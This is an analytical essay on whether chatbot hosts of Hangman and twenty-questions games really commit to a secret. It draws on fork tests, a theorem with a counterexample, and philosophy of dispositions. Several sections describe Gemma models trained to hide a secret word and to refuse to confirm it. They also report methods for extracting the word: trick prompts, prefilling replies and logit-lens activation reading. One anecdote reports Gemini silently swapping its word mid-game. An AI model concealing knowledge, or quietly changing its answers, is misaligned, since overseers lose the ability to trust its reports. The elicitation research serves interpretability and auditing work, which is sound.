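In over-confirmation, the host affirms the revealed object and at least one other. In state substitution, it denies the revealed object and affirms a different one. In all denial, it rejects every candidate, including the one it names when asked. The host in the table that shows state substitution would pass Huang and colleagues' test because it affirms exactly one object. The problem can be detected only by comparing its answers with the extra copy in which it reveals its object.

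The plain models, which were given only the visible transcript, did badly. The next table gives their percentage of self-consistent games and the results for hosts that kept all their private reasoning between turns.

| Model | Hangman, plain | Hangman, reasoning kept | Diagnosis, plain | Diagnosis, reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 94 | 2 | 66 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12 | 82 | 26 | 54 |
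| Qwen3 32B | 4 | 94 | 12 | 16 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12 | 98 | 14 | 82 |

A host that guessed independently on each of the five questions, saying yes one time in five, would pass 0.2 × 0.8⁴ of the time, or about 8 per cent. No other fixed chance of saying yes gives a higher pass rate. In the plain results, the Hangman scores of 2 to 12 per cent are therefore about what a host with no secret could get, but the 26 per cent for GPT-OSS 120B in the diagnosis game is clearly higher. That model often revealed the same condition, sarcoidosis, and such a strong preference could help it affirm one candidate and reject the rest.

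The models failed in different ways. GPT-OSS 20B mostly denied everything. GPT-OSS 120B did the same in the diagnosis game, but in Hangman it tended to confirm several words. Baldelli and colleagues repeated the Hangman test on this model with forks after two, four, six and eight turns. The plain host passed between 8 and 18 per cent of the time.

At least in Hangman, hosts with private reasoning could pass the test, and so could hosts with a short private notebook. With the best notebook design, Qwen3 235B was self-consistent in all 50 games. Qwen3 32B scored 16 per cent in the diagnosis game, but its plain version often gave the condition away in its visible replies. That counts as a failure whatever the host had chosen, so a low score in that column is not good evidence that the host lacked a choice.

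### A word that changed between turns

Baldelli and colleagues also tried Hangman on commercial chatbots on 25 November 2025. One of them, Google's Gemini 3, displayed summaries of its reasoning. In the first turn's summary, the secret word was "GALAXY", and the chatbot printed six blanks. The user then asked whether the word contained an A. In the next summary, the word was "JUNGLE", and the chatbot replied that there was no A.

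This was a single game with no fork, so it doesn't test question-independence in the same way. It does show that a choice was lost along with the reasoning that recorded it, because the next answer was false of the word first chosen. Someone reading only the visible conversation would find nothing wrong, since all the answers still fitted a six-letter word without an A.

### Evidence at temperature zero

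None of the fork tests by Baldelli and colleagues used greedy decoding. At a temperature of 0.3, chance can still affect each branch, so some of the failures may have come from sampling. This effect is probably small for clear preferences, since odds of 3 to 1 at a temperature of 1 become about 39 to 1 at 0.3, but it could matter more where "yes" and "no" are almost tied.

Baldelli and colleagues say that greedy decoding with a fixed prompt would always lead to a single secret. This is true if the whole conversation before the reveal stays fixed, but it gives no reason to expect the same secret after different questions.

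Huang and colleagues came closer to greedy decoding, though the lowest temperature in their results is 0.1. They also tried top-p, a setting that limits the choice to the most probable tokens. When the choice is between "yes" and "no", a top-p of 0.1 should leave only the more probable one, which amounts to greedy decoding. The August 2024 GPT-4o should then have given the same answer to each question every time, but it said yes to the number seven in 82 per cent of conversations.

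The results at a temperature of 0.1 are similarly odd. In 20 per cent of cases at a temperature of 1, the model said yes to six. By the temperature formula, this should fall to about one in a million at 0.1, but the observed figure was 8.5 per cent. The model's scores probably varied between runs, as they often do on commercial servers. These results can't show what the model would do if its output were strictly repeatable.

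Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, ran a test with the temperature set to zero. The host had to pick one of ten numbers or one of ten objects and answer questions about it. After every turn, the experimenters copied the conversation and asked the copy which item the host had selected, so that this question never entered the main game. They also branched the game, asking the host different questions after the same beginning.

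GPT-4o changed the item it named after 43 per cent of turns in the number game and 23 per cent in the object game. It changed at least once in every game, although an automated judge found no contradictions in its answers. GPT-4o is much like the four-object host, which gives consistent answers but would name the dog at one point and the eagle at another. Across all the models, the rate of change per turn ranged from 17 to 100 per cent for numbers and from 11 to 38 per cent for objects. A few versions with extra reasoning could not run at temperature zero, but the pattern also appears in those that did.

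Luo and colleagues also trained a model, Qwen 2.5 14B, to name the same item from turn to turn. One version of the training cut the rate at which the item changed from 37 to 14 per cent. But the model didn't get any better at answering questions, as the judge still found contradictions in every game.

Luo and colleagues describe the result as drift in the model's internal belief, but Shkolnikov objects that there may have been no earlier belief to drift. The extra question might only draw out whatever the network favours at that moment. This disagreement makes little difference to question-independence, because a greedy host fails that condition if one more question changes the object it would name, whether or not it ever had a belief.

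Shkolnikov's own experiment avoids the problem of sampling by reading the probabilities directly. It gave two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, a list of ten options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When asked later which they had chosen, the models spread their answers over all ten options, and their answers changed when questions were repeated during the game. When the instructions instead stated that the secret choice was option 8, the models put about 99.9 per cent of the probability on it, and their answers to repeated questions almost stopped changing.

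Shkolnikov argues that the first group of models can't have made a choice by the time they replied "DONE", because every run had the same text and therefore the same internal state. But this rules out only a choice that differs from run to run. A host could make the same choice in every run, as the one that always defends the dog does. The spread of answers is better evidence against that possibility than the identical states are.

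A full test of the determinism objection would need to use greedy decoding with repeatable output, keep no record of the object, and put different questions to copies of the same game. None of these experiments does all three. *Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026) forks games of twenty questions at temperature zero, but the host writes its selected object in every reply, which leaves a record of the choice.

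The missing experiment would take little compute. An experimenter could run an open-weight model with greedy decoding and arithmetic routines that make its output repeatable, and copy the game before the first question. Each of 20 copies would get a different question about the object, and the experimenter would check whether any object fits all 20 answers. If none does, the model has no object that is independent of the questions, even though its reply to each question was fixed in advance. If one does, the next step is to try longer sequences of questions.

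## The view that commitment is a disposition of the network

A host does not need to store its object if it can work out the same object again at every turn. The weights do not change during a game, and the opening prompt stays in the transcript, so the network has both whenever it processes a question. If the weights and the prompt together lead to one object, the host can work out that object each time and answer accordingly.

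Write D(p) for the object that the network arrives at from the opening prompt p, and R for the rule of the game, which gives the right answer to each question about each object. The reply at turn t is then:

yₜ = R(D(p), Hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

This host is still transcript-only, because the prompt is part of the visible text. But under the determinism objection the object was F(p, x₁, …, xₙ), which can change with the questions. D(p) doesn't depend on the questions, so this host would answer according to the same object whatever the guesser asked. It also doesn't need greedy decoding, because sampling will rarely make a difference if the network gives nearly all the probability to the answer that is correct for D(p).

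### A plan in the weights

Benzon made a similar claim about stories in *The idea that ChatGPT is simply “predicting” the next word*. The post was a reply to Stephen Wolfram, who had said in a video that ChatGPT writes one word at a time without a global plan. Benzon had asked ChatGPT for stories in many separate sessions and kept getting the same five stages: an opening situation, a disturbance, a plan, a fight and a celebration. By the end of the discussion, Benzon accepted that the network only predicts the next token, but held that a story's plan is "smeared" across its 175 billion weights and that the network in effect reassembles the plan for every token.

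One commenter objected that ChatGPT would shape a story the same way even if someone else had written the first half, so the shape can't come from a plan that ChatGPT made. This is a good argument against a plan made at the start of the session, but a weaker one against a standing tendency, which should show up no matter who wrote the first half.

A harder question came from rif a. saurous, who asked whether the number in the guessing game would also be spread through the weights, or only the intention to pick a number later. Benzon replied that "lots of things" are, which doesn't settle the question. A host needs a tendency towards one particular object, whereas a tendency to tell stories in five stages favours only a general pattern. In Benzon's nearest example, three stories out of well over a dozen requests had elements of "Jack and the Beanstalk". That is a noticeable preference, but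 the model didn't come close to telling the same story every time.

The thread's comparison with web cookies helps explain how a particular object could last. Many cookies contain only a reference number, which the website looks up in its own records. Similarly, the opening prompt doesn't contain the word "planet", but the network might turn it into "planet" every time. One difference is that a website makes a separate record for each visitor, whereas the weights give the same result to everyone who sends the same prompt.

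Another commenter proposed a thought experiment in which a person reads a text and is asked for the next word. The person's brain is then rewound to the moment before the question, and the process repeats with the longer text. The person could not carry a plan from one word to the next, yet the result would read as if there had been one. Similarly, if the first word that comes to this person's mind is always "planet", the person can host a perfect game of Hangman despite forgetting everything after each guess.

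JBlack accepted that a network could behave like this but thought it very unlikely. Such a network would have to change its story in response to a user's instructions about the content but not in response to "mere questions about it". JBlack thought this was too delicate a balance for any training method to aim at, and that it would be easier to train a system with a private memory to consult that memory.

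### The impossibility theorem

Baldelli and colleagues published a theorem that seems to rule out commitment without a record. It concerns games in which the host privately chooses a secret from a set of at least two and answers according to a fixed rule, and it uses two definitions:

- A host has hidden-state consistency if there is some fixed secret s for which its reply at every turn is R(s, Hₜ₋₁, xₜ), the reply that the rules require for s.
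- A host has public underdetermination if, until the rules of the game pin the secret down, at least one other secret also fits the transcript.

The theorem states that no transcript-only host can guarantee both. The proof runs as follows.

1. Suppose that at least two secrets, s and s′, fit the transcript so far.
2. The user can ask a question for which s and s′ require different replies.
3. If the true secret is s, a consistent host must give one reply, and if it is s′, the host must give the other.
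4. The transcript is the same in both cases, so a transcript-only host has the same probabilities for its reply in both.
5. Those probabilities cannot give the right reply with certainty in both cases. The host is therefore inconsistent for at least one of the secrets.

### A host that always plays "planet"

A host that plays "planet" in every game of Hangman is a counterexample to the theorem as stated. Suppose the guesser tries D, A, T, L and N in that order.

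| Guess | Host's reply | Some other words that still fit |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Six blanks | Peanut, quaint, plaint |
| D | Not in the word | Peanut, quaint, plaint |
| A | Third letter | Peanut, quaint, plaint |
| T | Sixth letter | Peanut, quaint, plaint |
| L | Second letter | Plaint |
| N | Fourth letter | None |

Every reply is the one the rules require for "planet", so the host has hidden-state consistency. Other words fit the transcript until the last guess, so it also has public underdetermination. It stores nothing, so it is a transcript-only host.

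The proof goes wrong for this host at step 3. Both "planet" and "peanut" fit the transcript, but there is no game in which this host's secret is "peanut". The proof correctly shows that the host would give wrong answers if the secret were "peanut", but consistency requires only that all the replies be right for some secret, and they are right for "planet". The proof replaces "some secret" with "every secret that still fits", a confusion similar to the one in the determinism objection between one object per game and one object for all games.

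The theorem becomes correct if the secret is allowed to vary. Suppose two games begin with the same text, but the secret is "planet" in one and "peanut" in the other. In both games, the guesser asks whether the secret contains an L. The right answer is yes in the first game and no in the second, but a transcript-only host has the same probability of saying yes in both, so it can't be certain to answer correctly in both. If every two secrets can be told apart by some question, a transcript-only host that never makes a mistake must therefore have the same secret whenever the opening text is the same, which means its secret must be some D(p).

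So the argument rules out a secret that could differ between two games with identical openings, but not one that the weights and the prompt fix between them. Most people want the first kind from a host, since Hangman would soon get dull if the opponent always picked the same word.

The task requires the host to choose its secret privately at the start, and defenders of the theorem could deny that a host with one constant secret has chosen anything. But the theorem would then depend on the host's lack of memory and also on a view of what choosing is, which is the matter in dispute.

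Baldelli and colleagues don't discuss a host with a constant secret, although they found that one of their models favoured the word "planet". Kocakir and Ugurdag come closer to discussing one. They restate the theorem for Bulls-and-Cows in terms of an "intended" secret (their quotation marks), and add that nothing available to the host distinguishes between two numbers that both fit the transcript. They also rule out keeping the secret in the weights, which "cannot hold per-conversation information".

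A number that is the same in every conversation is not information specific to any one conversation. A host that always used 73685 would answer the guess 12345 with one digit in the right place and one in the wrong place. That answer would fit 3,168 of the 27,216 possible numbers, and the host would never contradict itself if it scored correctly. The weights do distinguish 73685 from the other 3,167 numbers, even though the transcript doesn't.

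### What such a commitment costs

A secret of this kind isn't well hidden, because anyone who can run the model can learn the object before asking a question in the real game. Even without access to the weights, a user of a commercial chatbot can open a second conversation, send the same opening prompt and immediately ask what the object is. If the host samples its replies, a few repetitions will show which object it favours.

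In the protocol that Kocakir and Ugurdag propose, a server draws a secret number and publishes a fingerprint of it, known as a hash, before the first guess. At the end, the guesser can check the revealed number against the fingerprint. The server also includes a long random string, called a salt, in the calculation, because otherwise the guesser could compute the fingerprints of all 27,216 possible numbers and see which one matched. A host with a dispositional commitment has nothing that corresponds to the salt, because only the prompt, which the guesser wrote, and the weights, which the guesser can query, fix the host's object.

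The object may also change when the prompt does. Benzon found that "Tell me a story" reliably produced fantasy, while asking for a realistic or a true story produced something quite different. The model that favoured seven among the numbers from 1 to 10 gave erratic answers for other ranges. Baldelli and colleagues reproduce notes from GPT-OSS 120B's private notebook in Hangman, where the secret is "planet" under one set of system instructions and "puzzle" under another. These are single games with some randomness in the sampling, so the difference may be due to chance, but a commitment that depends on the prompt could easily vary in this way.

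One advantage of sensitivity to the prompt is that the object can vary between games. If the guesser begins with an arbitrary label, such as "This is game 4817", the network could in principle map each label to a different object and answer consistently with it throughout the game. The host's own first reply could have the same effect. A commenter in the thread noted that a network can select a token that signals the state to be preserved. For example, sampling might produce "Ready" in one game and "I'm ready" in another, and the network might then answer as if the object were a cup after the first and a whisk after the second. The host would then come close to writing its object in code in the visible conversation, which Shanahan and colleagues accepted as a way to make a choice.

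### Favourite secrets

Ordinary models are strongly biased towards certain secrets. Baldelli and colleagues counted the secrets their four models named at the reveal and found that each model repeatedly named the same few.

| Model | Favoured Hangman word | Favoured medical condition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | Python | Primary biliary cholangitis |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Planet | Sarcoidosis |
| Qwen3 32B | Elephant | Cushing's syndrome |
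| Qwen3 235B | Apple | Sarcoidosis |

The concentration was most severe in GPT-OSS 120B's choice of "planet". The two Qwen models varied slightly more in Hangman. In the diagnosis game, the models kept choosing the same few rare diseases, although the prompt asked for a "random, realistic, but non-obvious" condition. Baldelli and colleagues call this mode collapse, meaning that a model's outputs cluster around a few of the possible values. They suggest that the choice of "python" reflects the amount of computer code in the training data.

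These preferences show that the weights and the prompt can largely determine the object, but they are weaker evidence of commitment than they look. The counts are grouped by game and model, so they may include hosts that had written the word in a notebook. They also cover only what a host names when someone asks for the secret, whereas a dispositional commitment requires a tendency to deny other words too. In the fork tests, the plain version of GPT-OSS 120B often said yes to several words, so a model can have a strong tendency to name "planet" without a matching tendency to deny "peanut".

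### Words trained into the weights

Researchers have also created a disposition of this kind deliberately. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight Google model, to play a game based on Taboo, in which a player describes a word without saying it. Each version had its own secret word, such as "moon", "smile" or "dance".

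The secret word appeared neither in the training conversations nor in the prompts. To produce the training data, the researchers gave a more capable model the word and had it write conversations of three to five turns, in which an assistant gave hints and a user asked for more or guessed wrongly. They checked that no conversation contained the word or its common variants. The model being trained received only the hints, so it had to infer the word from them.

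The researchers then tried to recover each word, using greedy decoding and a fixed seed. The table gives the percentage of the 20 models for which each method recovered the word at least once in ten attempts.

| Method | Word found |
|---|---|
| Asking for the word directly | 0% |
| Prompts designed to trick the model | 17.5% |
| Starting the model's reply with a phrase such as "My secret word is" | 15% |
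| The same, after three rounds of hints | 70% |
| Having another model guess from the hints | 95% |
| Reading the network's activations, one guess | 35% |
| Reading the network's activations, five guesses | 75% |

The most useful result for the dispositional view is that another model could guess the word from the hints. It made ten attempts, each with a different request for a hint, and its most frequent guess was correct for 80 per cent of the models. So most of the models kept describing the same word when the wording of the request changed. In a sample conversation, the "moon" model also answered questions much as a twenty-questions host would. When the user asked whether the object had a round shape, the model replied that people often describe its shape as round, though it is not perfectly spherical.

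The jump from 15 to 70 per cent after three rounds of hints is harder to interpret, because a network could infer the word from the hints in the transcript without any earlier tendency towards it.

The researchers read the activations with a technique called the logit lens, which converts the network's internal numbers partway through the computation into word probabilities, as if that were the last step. In the example they show, the probability of "smile" peaked in the later layers while the model was giving hints, although the word never appeared in its reply. The researchers averaged these probabilities over the whole reply, left out the words the model had written, and took the highest-scoring words as guesses.

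The same group ran a stricter study with three of these words, "gold", "moon" and "flag" (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*). They mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation during training, because training on a narrow set of examples can create artificial biases in a model's activations that make the secret too easy to find. They then used a new prompt that told the models to "Think about one specific word" and give one clear hint about it, but left the choice of word to the model. They collected 1,000 replies at a temperature of 1 and had GPT-4 rate how clearly each one pointed to the trained word. The trained models scored about as well as the original Gemma model did when its prompt included the word. The disposition therefore persisted under both a new prompt and random sampling.

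They also tested how much a reader could learn from the activations beyond what the hints revealed. A smaller model that saw a single exchange with a hint guessed the word 42 per cent of the time. When it also saw a list of words extracted from the trained network's activations, it was right about 85 per cent of the time. With lists extracted in the same way from the original, untrained network, it was right between 9 and 30 per cent of the time. Both networks were processing the same text, so the useful information must have come from the training.

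Guessing was much less successful when the user demanded the secret outright. The trained model usually refused, and the guesser's success rate was about 1 per cent from the reply alone and 4 per cent at best with help from the activations. The most successful method, which had the trained model write the user's side of the conversation, reached only 7 per cent. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model doesn't need to use the word to refuse, so the word is often missing from its activations. A commenter on the LessWrong post *There is no one there* suggested that an activation pattern is the closest thing a language model has to a number that a person is holding in mind. In these models, the network produces such a pattern when a hint requires it, as one would expect of a disposition, and doesn't keep it active throughout the game.

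*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports evidence that the secret word can be present in a network before it writes any of its hint. The study examined the activations of 21 Taboo models only at the two formatting tokens that open each assistant turn. It grouped similar activations and kept the groups that appeared in the trained model but not in the original model when it read the same transcripts. In 17 of the 21 models, the secret word was among the four words closest to one of these groups, and in 12 it was the closest.

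This partly addresses JBlack's doubt that training could produce such a disposition. A few hundred example conversations were enough to make a small model return to one word across many prompts. But each Taboo model has only one word, and it would be much harder to derive a different object from each opening prompt and answer every question consistently with it.

The researchers also departed from the rules of twenty questions by training these models never to confirm the word, even when the user guesses it. The "moon" model is therefore supposed to avoid answering yes when asked whether the word is "moon", and in a fork test it would probably look like a host that denies everything. Its hints would be better evidence of whether it has a word than its answers to direct guesses.

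## Whether a disposition to name an object amounts to having chosen it

A host that always plays "planet" may have chosen the word, or it may just have a tendency to produce it. Philosophers have long debated whether people's beliefs and intentions are more than tendencies to behave in certain ways. That debate is relevant because a person who has thought of a dog for twenty questions believes that the secret object is a dog and intends to answer accordingly. We can ask whether a chatbot's tendency has the same structure without assuming that chatbots have beliefs.

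### Retrieving an object or forming one

At any moment, people are thinking about very few of their beliefs. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), Harry believes plaid ties are hideous, but he rarely thinks about it. Philosophers call a belief occurrent while someone is thinking about it and dispositional the rest of the time.

In 1994 the philosopher Robert Audi distinguished a dispositional belief from a disposition to believe, which is a readiness to form a belief that one does not yet have. Most people have never considered that 4,817 is greater than 212, but they would believe it as soon as someone asked, and would answer as quickly as they would give their own address. According to a passage quoted in *Epistemic Presentism* (Palermos, 2018), a person reaches a dispositional belief by "a retrieval process that draws on memory", whereas a disposition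 to believe requires a process that forms the belief.

A disposition to believe is more than a capacity to believe. *Rational Belief*, a review of Audi's collected papers in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that a person with the disposition already has the basis for the belief and only has to think of the proposition to believe it. Someone who would have to look up the date of a battle has only the capacity to believe that it took place in 1415.

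By analogy, a model that would say "dog" if asked may be disposed to choose a dog without having chosen one. The request to reveal the object may start the process that picks it. The host with four objects works this way, applying its alphabetical rule only when the guesser asks for the object.

A transcript-only host starts over at every turn, but it can still do something much like retrieving an object. The same text produces the same activations, so if the network arrives at "planet" while processing the opening prompt, it will do so again on every later turn and can use the result when processing each new question. If it arrives at "planet" only when processing the request to reveal the word, the host is making its choice at that point.

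Audi's distinction therefore depends on where in the text the object first appears. The study of 21 Taboo models comes close to testing this, since it found traces of the secret word before the models wrote their hints. However, it examined the tokens that open the model's turn, which come after the user's message. To show that a host had an object before the questions, an experimenter would have to find it in the activations for the opening prompt and show that later answers depend on it.

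Palermos rejects Audi's first category, dispositional belief, arguing that people believe only what they are currently thinking and that everything else in memory is a disposition to believe. On that view, even a person with a good memory does not believe "my object is a dog" while thinking about something else. This would remove the contrast between the chatbot and a forgetful but consistent host, but only by denying that people hold any beliefs they are not currently thinking about.

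### Accounts on which dispositions are enough

Dispositionalists hold that believing something is just having the right dispositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief illustrates the view with Rudolfo, an alien who comes to Earth and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. He behaves just like anyone else in those roles, and it seems natural to say he believes that a field goal is worth three points, although nobody knows what is inside his head. If he has the right behaviour and tendencies, a dispositionalist sees no further fact about whether he really believes it.

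The same reasoning gives the dispositional view of commitment its strongest case. Suppose that, however the game went, a host would answer every question as "planet" requires and would name "planet" whenever asked. A critic who insists that the host still has not chosen "planet" must say what is missing, and why it matters if it could never affect an answer.

But dispositional accounts usually require much more than a readiness to give one answer. Schwitzgebel, a leading defender of such accounts, relies on Gilbert Ryle's point that beliefs are "multi-track" dispositions. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010), he quotes Ryle's example of someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin and is ready to say so, to agree when others say so and to object when they deny it. Similarly, a host with a dog in mind should answer yes to "Is it alive?" and no to "Is it an instrument?",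 give hints that fit a dog, and name the dog at the end. That is close to question-independence, so these accounts do not support the claim that a readiness to name an object is a commitment to it.

Schwitzgebel also allows for intermediate cases. *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (Moore 2023), a critique of his account, discusses Ben, who has received an email about a closed bridge. Ben may complain to his wife and start planning another route, but he only partly matches the pattern for believing that the bridge is closed. On Schwitzgebel's account, he believes it in some respects and not in others. The plain version of GPT-OSS 120B looks similar, because it often named "planet" but also tended to confirm other words.

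One objection to dispositional accounts is that no single belief determines behaviour by itself. Someone who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry. Similarly, a host's answers reveal its object only if the host is trying to answer truthfully. Another objection is that people can conceal what they believe, like a Muscovite in 1937 who privately condemned Stalin's purges. Many dispositionalists respond by including private thoughts and feelings among the relevant dispositions. This response is harder to apply to a chatbot, because people disagree about what would count as its private reactions.

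A disposition can also be present while something blocks it. Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge entails dispositional belief*, discuss Kate, who has memorised the year of Queen Elizabeth's death but panics in an exam and goes blank. She writes "1603", feeling that she is guessing. They argue that she believed all along that Elizabeth died in 1603, because the information was still in her memory and guided her answer, and that panic only masked the disposition. The Taboo models' refusal to confirm their words may mask a disposition in the same way, since their hints still pointed to the right word.

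### When asking creates the commitment

The simplest way to define a disposition uses a single conditional. The philosopher David Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, states this simple conditional analysis, which he rejects, roughly as follows:

x is disposed at time t to give response r to stimulus s if and only if, were s to happen to x at t, x would give r.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dispositions traces the link between dispositions and conditionals to Rudolf Carnap's work of 1936–7. For example, a vase is fragile if it would break when dropped. The corresponding definition for the game is that a host is committed to X if and only if it would say X when asked. If this were right, the guesser could find out with one question whether the host had chosen an object.

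C. B. Martin's 1994 counterexample involves a dead wire connected to a machine called an electro-fink. As *Minkish dispositions* describes it, the machine detects when a conductor touches the wire and makes the wire live for as long as the contact lasts. Current would flow if a conductor touched the wire, so the simple analysis implies that the wire is live, but it is dead until a conductor does. Lewis calls this a finkish lack of a disposition because testing the wire for the disposition gives it the disposition.

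A request to reveal the object can work like the electro-fink, by creating the commitment it is supposed to detect. If the guesser asks the four-object host for its object before any other question, it says "dog". That word is now in the transcript, so a host that reads its earlier answers can keep later ones consistent with it. Before the request, the host was already disposed to say "dog" if asked, but it was not committed to the dog, because a different line of questions would have led it to the violin.

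Lewis considers the complaint that Martin's machine is too fantastic to be a convincing example because it requires instantaneous causation. The chatbot version does not require it. The network processes the request and usually writes several words, such as "I was thinking of a", before it names an object, so the request has plenty of time to influence the choice.

If the machine runs in reverse, a touch makes a live wire go dead. The wire then has a finkish disposition, which disappears when someone tests it. A defender of the dispositional view could use this idea to excuse failed fork tests, saying that the four-object host was committed to the dog until the question "Is it an instrument?" destroyed the commitment. Without some limit, this excuse would explain away every failure.

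Lewis's own analysis provides such a limit. He says that a thing has a disposition if it has some intrinsic property B (one that does not depend on its surroundings) and the stimulus and B would together cause the response if the thing kept B for long enough after the stimulus. B must include everything within the thing that contributes to the response. A live wire with a reversed electro-fink meets this condition, because the current would flow if the wire stayed live.

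The four-object host fails. Its list of objects and its rule of saying yes whenever an object on the list allows it determine its answers. If it keeps both and the guesser asks "Is it an instrument?", it still says yes, because the drum and the violin are on the list, whereas the correct answer for the dog is no. The host therefore had no commitment to the dog for the question to destroy.

Lewis also describes a glass that loses one basis for its fragility when struck but immediately gains another. It breaks, but not because of the fragility it had before. The basis for a host's disposition to name an object can change in a similar way. The four-object host would name the dog at the start because "dog" comes first in the alphabet. After it has said yes to "Is it alive?" and "Does it bark?", it would name the dog because nothing else is left. An experimenter who asked for the object in copies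 of the game at both points would get the same answer, although the host had no commitment that lasted between them.

*Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* describes the rejection of the simple conditional analysis as the standard view. The analysis still has a few defenders, including Choi and Gundersen, and *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* tries to rebut their defences.

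### A tendency divided between two objects

Some hosts favour one object without naming it every time. Suppose a host has a 60 per cent tendency to name a dog and a 40 per cent tendency to name a violin. This is a real disposition, but it is a disposition to name one of two objects, so it is not single-valued.

If the host draws again at every turn and ignores its earlier answers, it will soon contradict itself. The chance that k answers all fit the same object, when every question separates the dog from the violin, is:

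0.6ᵏ + 0.4ᵏ

If the host ignores its earlier answers, the chance that its answers are consistent is 52 per cent for two questions and about 9 per cent for five. A host that considers its earlier answers can avoid contradictions, but its first answer then settles which object it has. If the guesser asks "Is it alive?" at the start of two copies of the game, the answers will differ 48 per cent of the time.

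Greedy decoding can turn this divided tendency into a tendency toward a single object. Suppose the network gives "yes" a probability equal to the total share of the objects for which yes is the right answer. If the dog has a 60 per cent share, the correct answer for the dog is always the more probable one, so greedy decoding makes the host answer as if the object were the dog, whatever the guesser asks. Each answer that rules out the violin increases the dog's share.

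The favourite needs more than half of the total for this to work. If the shares are 40 per cent for a dog, 35 for a drum and 25 for a violin, the greedy host names the dog when asked at the start. But it says yes to "Is it an instrument?", because the drum and violin together have 60 per cent, and it would then name the drum. Real models do not always answer in proportion to such shares. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o roughly fits, since it settled more firmly on seven as the temperature fell, but the models that denied every number do not.

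The single-valued disposition also may not belong to the network. Lewis describes Willie, a weakling and a pacifist who is dangerous to mess with because he has a very big brother. Lewis denies that the protective disposition is Willie's own, since its basis is in the brother. In the 60/40 case, the greedy rule corresponds to the brother. The network alone has a divided tendency, and only the network and the decoding rule together have a disposition to name the dog. A network that gave the dog a probability of 99.99 per cent would almost always name it even without the greedy rule.

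### Intention and reconsideration

Choosing an object resembles forming an intention at least as much as it resembles forming a belief. The philosopher of action Michael Bratman argues that intentions are not just combinations of desires and beliefs. In *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), he points out that people often settle on a plan in advance, sometimes when several options are equally attractive. If a person's desires and beliefs favor no option, something else must explain why they go on to follow one plan rather than another.

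In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman uses the example of intending to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. He then has to work out how to get to the airport. His plan to meet an old friend that afternoon rules out the afternoon limousine, so he considers only a cab or a bus. If he settles on a cab at six, he will normally try to take one then. Intentions thus limit which options a person considers later and control what the person does when the time comes.

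A host that recomputes "planet" at every turn can still use the word to reject a guess of S and to decide which blanks to fill in. For these purposes, it makes no difference whether the host looked the word up or worked it out again.

Near-ties are harder for a host that recomputes its word each turn. If "planet" and "puzzle" are almost equally probable, a small rounding difference could lead the network to "planet" on one turn and "puzzle" on the next, because recomputing finds only the word that is more probable at that moment. A host with a stored choice can pick either word, perhaps at random, and keep to it even after the reason for preferring it has gone.

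Bratman also calls resistance to reconsideration "a defining feature of intention". Someone who has decided to go to the theatre may arrive to find that the tickets cost more than expected, or hear about a string quartet playing nearby. If they were deciding from scratch, they might choose the concert. But reconsidering takes time and can upset other plans, so it may be reasonable to go to the theatre anyway. In other cases, reconsidering would lead to the same decision because the reasons for it are as strong as ever. Bratman regards this stability as derivative, since it comes from the reasons and not from the intention.

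A recomputed choice seems to be stable only because the host reaches "planet" every time from the same prompt and weights. A better test would be to add something that would have changed the choice if it had come earlier. Suppose a remark about musical instruments in the opening prompt would have led the host to choose "violin", but the guesser makes the remark only after the third question. A host that works out its word strictly from the opening prompt will stay with "planet". The remark can therefore influence the choice if it comes in the opening prompt but not if it comes later, as one would expect of an intention.

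An actual network, however, processes the later remark along with the opening prompt, and nothing in its design forces it to ignore the remark when producing a word, so it would have to learn to do so. Such learning could still produce something like an intention, since Bratman thinks people avoid reconsidering mostly out of habit rather than deliberation. The main difference is that this host doesn't save effort as people do by not reconsidering, because it repeats the work every turn.

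### Conditions for having chosen

The table compares three hosts on five conditions. "Favourite" here means an object that the weights and the opening prompt together lead to, and that the host uses for all its answers.

| Condition | Greedy host without a favourite | Host with a favourite | Host with a stored choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-valued | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Question-independent | No | Yes | Yes |
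| Formed before the questions | No | In part | Yes |
| A cause of the answers | No | Possibly | Yes |
| Resistant to revision | No | In part | Yes |

The greedy host is single-valued only in that it names the same object every time from the same transcript, provided the server's arithmetic is repeatable. One more question can lead it to name something else, so it fails on question-independence and on resistance to revision. It also fails on causation, because its answers determine which object it names at the end, when the object should have determined the answers.

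The table's definition of a favourite makes it question-independent. Measurements are still needed to show how many real chatbots have such a favourite for a given prompt.

It is unclear whether a chatbot that tends to name a particular object has chosen it before the questions begin, even though training produced the tendency before the game. Someone who decided last week to use "planet" in every game has already chosen it, while someone to whom "planet" simply occurs first each time is only disposed to choose it. A network is more like the first person if it arrives at "planet" while processing the opening prompt, and more like the second if it does so only when a question requires it. The tendency is in place either way, so the object is at least partly settled before the questions begin.

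Whether the favourite causes the answers also depends on how the network works. The encyclopedia's entry on belief describes a chess computer that almost always brings its queen out early, although nothing in its program represents that aim. The habit emerges from many separate strategies. A host might similarly produce all the right answers for "planet" through separate associations that never involve the word itself. The object would then summarise the answers well but would not cause them. An experimenter could test this by suppressing the network's internal pattern for "planet". If all the answers changed together, the favourite would count as the host's choice.

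The favourite resists revision only in part, because its definition requires it to stay the same under questioning but not after other things a guesser might write. A host could keep "planet" through 20 questions and then switch after a casual remark about violins.

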